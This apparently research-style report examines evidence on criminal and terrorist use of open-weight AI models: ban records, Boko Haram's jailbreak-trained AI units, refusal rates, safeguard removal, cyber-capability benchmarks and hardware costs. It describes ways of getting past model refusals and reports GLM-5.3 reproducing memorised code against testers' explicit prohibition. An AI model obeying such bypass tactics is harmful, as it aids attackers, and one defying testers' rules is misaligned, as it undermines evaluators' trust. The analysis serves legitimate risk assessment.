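Anthropic staff used a standard catalogue of hacking techniques to classify attackers' activity in the company's own records (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). According to a companion text, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats*, they studied 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The count includes only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

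Many of the 832 accounts may never have been used in a successful attack, but one company's records contained 15 times as many examples as Positive Technologies found in its worldwide review. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI have no such records for copies of their models that run on other people's machines, so they could not produce a comparable study even if the abuse were just as common.

A company that receives a phishing email or finds malware on its network sees what the model produced but not the model itself, as IBM did with Slopoly. To find the requests sent to a local model, investigators would have to seize or gain access to the attacker's equipment, or wait for the attacker to make a mistake.

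Hackers' mistakes should expose users of open and closed models more evenly than bans do, because a coding agent can save a record of its work on the machine where it runs, whichever model it uses. Still, the logs that Talos recovered are weak evidence that hackers prefer closed models. Talos describes collecting the logs of programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with closed models. A hacker who runs a local model with a homemade script would be harder to find this way.

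Some criminals also choose local models because their use is hard to observe. Check Point Research (2026) quotes a forum user who recommends self-hosting open models to avoid monitoring. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) lists self-hosting as one of four ways attackers obtain AI, along with misusing commercial models, using stolen accounts and buying criminal tools. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports growing interest in local models as a way to avoid monitoring, but no fundamentally new kind of attack. The criminals most worried about being monitored are therefore the most likely to be missing from the case files.

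Open models may be rare in documented attacks partly because attackers rarely needed them, and not only because their use is hard to detect. Closed models were better for most of this period, and some attackers in the OALABS and Talos logs easily got past their safeguards. Those attackers had little reason to accept a weaker model and the trouble of running it. The available counts do not distinguish rare use from failure to detect it. The same uncertainty applies to newer models, including GLM-5.3, to which nobody has publicly attributed an attack.

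Decoy servers could reduce the uncertainty, since they record what attackers ask for without a developer's help. Zenity's decoys caught three operators in about three months. But decoys attract only people looking for someone else's computer to use, so they miss criminals who run models on their own graphics cards.

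## Records of terrorist and extremist use

Most of the people in the forum posts and attack logs wanted money, and mass casualties would bring them little except more police attention. Terrorists and some other extremists want to kill, which is closer to the harm people fear most from stolen weights. They have used AI to prepare attacks, but most of the published cases involve ordinary commercial chatbots. Only a few involve open or uncensored models, and none of those ended in a known attack.

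### Thirty cases and seventy deaths

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that Hadley directs, keeps the broadest count in an incident tracker. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so some of the attackers may have had no political cause.

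The published totals do not show how many of these cases involved an open or uncensored model. It is possible that none of the eleven tools was run privately, since members of one group, Boko Haram, named six well-known chatbots between them. The tracker is therefore evidence that violent people use AI, but it does not yet show whether they use open-weight models.

A record that a suspect used AI doesn't show that AI caused the deaths in an attack. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) describes the charges over a car bomb that killed 11 people at the Red Fort in Delhi. Investigators say that one of the accused, the engineer of an al-Qaeda offshoot, had asked ChatGPT about building explosive rockets. Counting this as an AI-assisted attack would add 11 deaths to the total, although the reported questions were about a different weapon.

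To attribute a death to a model, investigators would have to know what the attacker asked, whether the answer played a part in the attack, and whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. Court records sometimes show what the attacker asked, but they rarely establish whether the attacker could have found the information without the model.

A model can also contribute without supplying any information. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) mentions Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. Chail had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further.

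### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of a terrorist group using AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both main factions used these tools to work on explosives and captured weapons, to plan attacks, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong.

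Each faction had a specialist unit that managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions up and received answers. Foreign jihadists brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreaks. One such session was for a group of 30 to 50 people. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members found a way around the refusal, asked their trainers for help or switched accounts.

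Boko Haram's accounts and subscriptions suggest that it used hosted services, although Meta and DeepSeek have both published model weights. HSToday's summary does not indicate that either faction ran a model on its own machines.

The former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and learn to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units. Juelich did not measure these effects and does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. A fighter can't easily tell whether a bomb improved because of a chatbot or because the bomb-maker had more practice. Still, people from rival factions described similar arrangements, which makes the account more credible than a boast on a forum.

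Other extremists besides Boko Haram have put money and effort into commercial chatbots. Researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told the German broadcaster DW they had seen extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. For the proxy argument, this is good evidence of intent. The way Boko Haram's units work also suggests that a group would need only a few people who could run a stolen model, since everyone else could send them questions.

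### The few cases with open or uncensored models

Rinaldo Nazzaro, founder of the neo-Nazi group The Base, has recommended an uncensored model to followers on Gab and Telegram. He said it would answer questions about crime, then told them, apparently in jest, not to use it for that. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* found no evidence of what, if anything, followers did with the model, and notes that the posts got little engagement. A New York police briefing from March 2023 describes messages in which Nazzaro allegedly asked ChatGPT, a closed model, about attacking the power grid. The Daily Dot obtained the briefing and reported on it in *ChatGPT advised infamous neo-Nazi on how to attack U.S. electrical grid* (2025).

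In January 2026 a user of a pro-Islamic State chatroom posted what looked like a conversation with a service called Uncensored AI about the amount of explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The user claimed that the paid version would explain how to make any explosive. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that the project's researchers asked the free version for such instructions and did not get them. The report does not identify the underlying model, which may have been open or closed. NPR cites the same post as an example of how people use altered models, so the two reports describe a single case.

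A clearer example of open-weight use is a propaganda video that an Islamic State supporter shared in May 2025. Its English subtitles were made with Whisper, a speech-recognition model whose weights OpenAI has published. Bolpagni (2025), in *AI-powered Translation*, found the video on a server with more than 10,800 users, one of whom praised the translation. But Whisper only transcribes and translates speech, and it has no refusals to remove.

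Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) describes an early-stage neo-Nazi project to build a language model for promoting Nazi ideology. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* cites research that may explain why neo-Nazis would want their own model. Violent racist extremists tend to distrust technology companies and prefer to build things themselves, whereas jihadists regard technology as neutral regardless of who made it. If so, the far right may turn to open models sooner than jihadists do, though two neo-Nazi examples are not enough to establish a pattern.

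### A test of what models will answer

Because so few cases reveal what a model contributed, Tech Against Terrorism also tested models directly. For its 2026 benchmark, it sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. According to Hadley, 23 of the models were open-weight. Each request had one version with a stated harmful purpose, one with no particular purpose, and one with a claimed research purpose.

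Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical request was the same. Many safeguards evidently depend on the user's stated purpose, which is easy to make up. Overall, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals, and in another 15 per cent the model first refused but then supplied the content.

Tech Against Terrorism also found that models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, knives or obtaining firearms. Removing the safeguards would therefore make a bigger difference to someone asking about explosives than to someone asking about the other three subjects, where most requests already got through.

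Two of the open models, uncensored versions that other people had made and posted online, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If each model received an equal share of the prompts, each figure rests on about 90 responses. The results confirm that removing refusals works for requests about terrorism, as it does for other harmful requests.

A model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer, so Hadley's team compared the responses with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond that. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, but one such answer among roughly 90 is a low threshold.

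Tech Against Terrorism calls these results a conservative floor, because it asked single questions in English and did not try again after a refusal. That is a fair description of how readily the models answer, since a persistent user would get more answers. But the results don't establish that the real danger is higher than the figures suggest, because nobody tested whether a person could carry out an attack with the help of the answers. The benchmark also can't show how often terrorists use such models, because it recorded only responses to the testers' own questions.

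### Whether terrorists would want a stripped model

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin doubt that generative AI will change terrorism much. They argue that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to get, and then find new uses for it. The Provisional IRA, for instance, timed its bombs with a small Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking was about to run out. While governments were warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, terrorists increasingly turned to knives and vehicles. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

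Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, and reports that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods. Written advice also can't fully replace skill gained through practice. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

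Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. An abliterated model on private hardware is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company can monitor or withdraw it, so by the sceptics' own criteria it is close to an ideal tool for terrorists. The best evidence is how easy such models have become to obtain. Thousands can be downloaded, and a free program makes new ones in minutes. Boko Haram's experience also supports the argument, because its factions needed training and spare accounts to get past refusals and would have needed neither with an uncensored model.

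Juelich's findings also show that the sceptics were wrong about how quickly a terrorist group could adopt AI. In May 2026 Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI. Two months later Juelich described units dedicated to it in both of Boko Haram's main factions. The sceptics may still be right about what kind of AI a terrorist group would choose and for what purpose, since Boko Haram used popular chatbots to improve the sort of attacks it already carried out.

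Even groups that worry about surveillance have not necessarily turned to local models. In June 2025 the magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told supporters to use AI and warned them about privacy. According to Broekaert and Clarke, it seemed to favour Leo, a hosted chatbot from Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser. They thought the advice showed a shallow understanding of the technology, which may be why it did not suggest a model that readers could run themselves.

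Hadley's argument is also weaker for the most capable models than for small ones. An uncensored model that runs on a laptop is cheap and simple, but less capable than the chatbots Boko Haram was already using. Hadley concedes that someone with home hardware can't run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, though a criminal or a company in a permissive country could offer a version with its safeguards removed as a service.

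The sceptics explain the record so far better, but much of it predates the conditions Hadley describes. Juelich conducted most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024 and some in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). Abliteration became easy only in late 2025. Plots from 2026 that involved an uncensored model may not reach a court for another year or more.

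### Chemical and biological weapons

There is no publicly documented case of a non-state group using an open model to try to make a chemical or biological weapon. The closest case involves ChatGPT. In November 2025 Indian police arrested a doctor from Hyderabad whom they accuse of trying to produce the poison ricin for the Islamic State. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the doctor followed detailed instructions from a handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. ChatGPT may have added very little to what the handler and search engines provided.

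*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that the doctor had not managed to isolate any ricin before the arrest. India's National Investigation Agency charged the doctor and two others in May 2026 (News On AIR, 2026). The case has not yet been tested in court (IBTimes UK, *Bio-Terror Alert*).

Attempts of this kind are so rare that the lack of a case with an open model proves little. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, or a little under one a year. That rate implies about three between mid-2023 and the end of 2026, with or without AI. If one plotter in ten used an open model, the chance of seeing no such case would be about 75 per cent. If half of them did, it would still be nearly 25 per cent. These are rough estimates for a single poison, but the true chance of finding no case is probably higher, because investigators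 would also have to discover which model a plotter had used and make it public.

This absence is evidence against a large surge. If open models had led to ten times as many ricin plots, there should have been around 30 in the same period, and police would probably have uncovered several. The absence is much weaker evidence about whether a better model could help one of the rare people who try.

None of the 40 or so ricin cases caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced only crude, impure material. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Glazzard and colleagues say it has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive. Some of the former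 Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed were open to using mass-casualty weapons, though the group's use of AI remained conventional.

If Klempner is right, past failures offer little reassurance, because a model that supplied the missing skill could help an attempt succeed even if no more people wanted to try. How much a model could help depends on which skill is missing. A chatbot can explain a procedure or suggest why it failed, but the plotter still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

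## Tests of what downloadable models can do and what they cost to run

Almost every open model in the cases so far was weaker than the best closed models of its time. If the gap was large, criminals' poor results with open models are weak evidence of what the same people would do with stolen frontier weights. Testers measure the gap by giving open and closed models the same tasks, mostly in hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

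Evaluators usually report how far an open model trails closed ones as a capability lag, which is the number of months between its release and that of the closed model with the most similar results. Because the lag measures time, it can hide large differences in ability. An open model that matches a closed one released four months earlier has a four-month lag, whether closed models have since improved a little or a lot.

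### The British tests of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The larger of the two tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner, and eight required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, although eight tasks are too few to judge expert work well.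 V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

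AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in hacking, so V4-Pro's lag there must have been longer than seven months.

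Estimates of the lag also depend on which abilities the testers include. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Zhang, the research institute Epoch AI estimated a general lag of six months to a year.

Open models seem to come closest to leading closed models on short tasks and to be further behind on long ones. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking ability or because they lost track of a long plan. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, points to the second explanation. Irregular found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to leading closed models on limited tasks, but the model solved none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios.

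### How four months can be a large gap

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which came out four months earlier. But closed models improved unusually fast in those four months. AISI says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

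The jump is visible in ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Each flaw has 16 levels of success, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent of the possible total, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

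When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios reported that its abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the running cost. CAISI's results do not support that comparison for hacking.

CAISI made these measurements on versions of the closed models that lacked outer safeguards, such as filters, but kept their trained refusals. The scores are therefore closer to what a thief could get from the weights than to what a paying customer gets. CAISI did not test abliterated versions of any model.

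### Kimi K3 completes an attack

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched the next strong open model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

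Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. The other nine must therefore have averaged about 15, so the overall average poorly describes what an attacker might get. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. Ten runs are too few to establish how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 40 per cent. The best closed models had succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

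Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same report, and never managed to run code of its choice. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

These results limit what earlier criminal use of open models can prove. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June 2026, stalled a third of the way through a network that nobody was defending. Before that summer, small actors could use open models for parts of an attack, but probably could not have relied on one to carry out a whole attack. The lack of such attacks up to then is therefore not evidence that these actors were restrained or incompetent.

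### GLM-5.3 and the closed models of April

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws in software by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios, the company published a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 scored. Outside testers have since broadly confirmed that the model is a large advance.

CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks but estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), sounds more alarming. It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from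 the public. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two findings are more consistent than they seem. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so if GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview, the open model would be four months behind.

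Anthropic competes with Z.ai and its business depends on keeping its weights private, so it has an interest in persuading governments and customers that open models are dangerous. It gains less from admitting that a free model nearly matches one of its own, and its main finding is consistent with the results of testers who do not sell models. Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models, yet Claude rarely refused the attacker in the OALABS logs. Anthropic's result applies only to the techniques it tried, and other attackers may do better.

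Anyone who has GLM-5.3's weights can remove its refusals, so their strength matters little here. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that attackers may not need to remove them. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak, but it never refused to work on ten ExploitBench tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose.

### How a faulty test made GLM-5.3 look harmless

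Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3 a score of 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The score was low because the model never submitted anything to the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute changed three settings that controlled how the model kept track of its earlier reasoning and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

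This time GLM-5.3 reached the top tier of success on eight flaws, and on seven of those it could run code of its choice. GLM-5.2 reached that tier on none. Opus 4.8 reached it on one and averaged a score of 5.22, but the institute did not retest it with the new settings, so comparing it with GLM-5.3 is less reliable. Four weeks earlier, the institute had reported that advanced exploit writing had spread to open models to a limited extent.

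Other testers gave GLM-5.3 similar scores. Z.ai reported about 8.7 and CAISI about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. Z.ai therefore does not seem to have exaggerated its model's score.

The first Japanese result would have been falsely reassuring. A model may fail a test because the test does not suit it, even if it has the ability being tested. Similarly, some of the criminals who complained on forums that local models were useless may have been using the wrong settings. Getting a strong model to perform still takes skill, but one person who finds the right settings can share them with everyone else.

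### Long attacks and memorised answers

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which the model had to choose how to gain access, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data.

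GLM-5.3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which completed none of the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Open-weight models may therefore still have lagged closed ones on long attacks by closer to eight months than four.

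In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorised from the model's training data contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the change without identifying why it is dangerous. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it.

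Models may have memorised answers to ExploitBench too, because the flaws and their fixes are public. A remembered exploit is as useful as one the model worked out to a criminal attacking companies that have not installed last year's updates. But a high score gained from memory would not mean that the model could find flaws nobody knows about.

### How far simulated networks resemble defended ones

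The Last Ones has no security staff or intrusion-detection software, and it does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that there is a route through it. An attacker on a real network may find no such route, and a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Ten attempts are therefore more likely to produce a success in this simulation than against a real company.

ExploitBench is artificial in a different way, because it runs V8 by itself. A complete browser has more layers of protection, including a sandbox that stops code in a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker with an exploit that succeeds on ExploitBench would usually need other exploits to get past these layers.

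Epoch AI came closer to real conditions by attacking up-to-date browsers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes for security flaws some time before they reach users, and an attacker can study a fix to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out and allowed it up to 48 hours. It wrote a working exploit for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A visitor only had to open a web page for the exploit to read a file on their computer and send it away. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

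The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in public with one that nobody had disclosed. Epoch AI reported the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed.

This is the strongest evidence that an open model could give a small actor an ability that used to require experts or restricted models. But it comes from an offline copy of the real situation. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and turn the stolen files into money.

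| Tester | What GLM-5.3 had to do | Result | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Exploit known flaws in V8 | About 9.8 of 16, best of three attempts | Mythos Preview: about 9.2, in an earlier CAISI test |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | The same, with one attempt each | 8.34 of 16 | Opus 4.8: 5.22, with the older settings |
| Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic | Write working browser exploits | 50 in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
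| Irregular | Complete multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
| Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI | Break into current browsers | All six Firefox versions; no success on Chrome | None |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a closed frontier model, in November 2026, after these tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it is better at discovering flaws. Moonshot AI has also followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Ament and colleagues thought might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

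### The thinner evidence on biology

Much less is public about whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon. In the best-known test, which is already old, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b by altering its weights, before publishing the model in August 2025. The test included questions about troubleshooting experiments and about tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down.

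According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points lower on those questions than o3, OpenAI's closed frontier model from four months earlier. Two other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b after concluding that doing so could add to the biological capabilities already available.

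If the scores are a fair measure, open models had nearly caught up with closed ones in this kind of advice a year before they did so in writing exploits. The record since August 2025 would then be better evidence about a stolen model's effect on biological plots than about its effect on hacking. But when the best models already score close to human experts on a test, a better model has little room to score higher, and answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one.

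In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results cannot show how much the answers would help anyone.

GLM-5.2 scored much closer to Mythos Preview on general science than on ExploitBench. It got 91.4 per cent on graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 92.9 for Mythos Preview, and 74.5 per cent on harder, olympiad-style science problems, compared with 83.0. These results suggest that a stolen frontier model would have less of an advantage over a downloadable one in scientific knowledge than in hacking, but neither set of questions is about weapons. AISI warns against using its hacking results to judge other abilities.

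### How much hardware a large model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the graphics cards running it. The weights' size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Compressed copies often use half a byte per parameter.

At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size that Hadley gave as beyond home hardware, occupy 1,400 gigabytes. The H200, one of the data-centre cards, or accelerators, on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights almost completely fill ten cards. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and a long attack involves a lot of text. Servers usually hold eight such cards, so a realistic minimum is two servers, with 16 cards in total.

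At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes of memory, which fits easily on an ordinary gaming graphics card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes, more than most consumer cards have.

GLM-5.3's hardware needs are harder to estimate because reports of its size conflict. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says it has 700 billion parameters and the same base as GLM-5.2, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. The smaller number may be more reliable because it was published after Z.ai released the weights, and eWeek's was published before. The difference matters less to a small actor than it might seem, because a model of either size would fit in one eight-card server.

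| Parameters | Memory for the weights at half a byte each | Fewest cards that hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | One gaming card |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Two 24 GB consumer cards |
| 320 billion (GLM-5.3, lower figure) | 160 GB | Two H200s |
| 700 billion (GLM-5.3, higher figure) | 350 GB | Three H200s |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Ten H200s |

Heavy compression can make a model's answers worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter and found no significant loss of quality, but storing a model this way takes twice the memory listed in the table. The 2.8-trillion-parameter model would then need at least 20 cards.

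### What it costs, and whom that keeps out

Data-centre cards cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so 16 would cost several hundred thousand. Renting is far cheaper for occasional use. If a card rented for $3 an hour, an illustrative round figure, one eight-card server for GLM-5.3 would cost $24 an hour. The two servers for the larger model would cost $48 an hour, which is $1,152 a day or about $35,000 a month.

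The first WormGPT's known income, perhaps $10,000 to $12,000, would have paid to run the larger model for nine or ten days. A seller with that income could not keep the model running for customers, but someone who needed it for a single attack could afford a day or two, and a successful ransomware gang could afford months.

Most people who use open models legally avoid these costs by paying a hosting company for each token. Hosting is cheap because many customers share the same cards. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got nowhere near the end. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

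Running GLM-5.3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679 and took 74 hours in total. That is about $17 a task, or $85 for each of the eight results in the top tier. Renting an eight-card server for 74 hours at $24 an hour would cost about $1,800, although running several tasks at once could reduce that.

Advertised costs of a single attack leave out the earlier work. Epoch AI paid about $1,000 in computing for each successful Firefox attack, but its whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. Its failed attempts on Chrome cost about as much again. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site, reports in a machine-written summary of press coverage that Anthropic found the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash could assemble a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because attacking a known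 flaw in an older version is much easier than attacking the current release, which GLM-5.3 failed to do in Epoch AI's experiment. Neither the $1,000 nor the $20.40 is what a beginner would pay to get started, but once somebody has published a working method, others can skip most of the preparation.

Each way of running a model shuts out different people:

- A small model on a home computer excludes almost nobody who owns a gaming card, but the model can't do much of what the tests above measured.
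- A hosted copy of GLM-5.3 costs little and requires no hardware. It mainly excludes people who are afraid of being monitored, perhaps more than it should. Epoch AI presented its work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.
- A rented server costs hundreds of dollars a day and calls for some technical skill. This rules out most of the people who pay $10 for a criminal chatbot, but not an organised group or a determined person with savings.
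- A pair of servers running all month for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too expensive for nearly all lone actors and for small sellers. Well-funded gangs could pay for it.

The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who took over other people's cloud accounts and ran open-weight models there. The price of computing is no obstacle for these attackers because the account owner is billed, but they still need to find an account that can rent enough GPUs and finish before the owner notices the charges.

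## What happened after strong weights got out

When a model's weights leak or are released, people who couldn't get them before can download them, and researchers can look for a change in crime. This gives evidence of whether anyone will use the model to do harm, which laboratory tests can't show. Private weights have leaked from at least three companies since 2022, and Chinese companies released three open models with growing hacking ability in the summer of 2026. Nobody has publicly traced a disaster to any of these six models. The three leaked models were too weak to cause one, and the strongest of the 2026 models has been out for little more than three months.

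### Three early leaks

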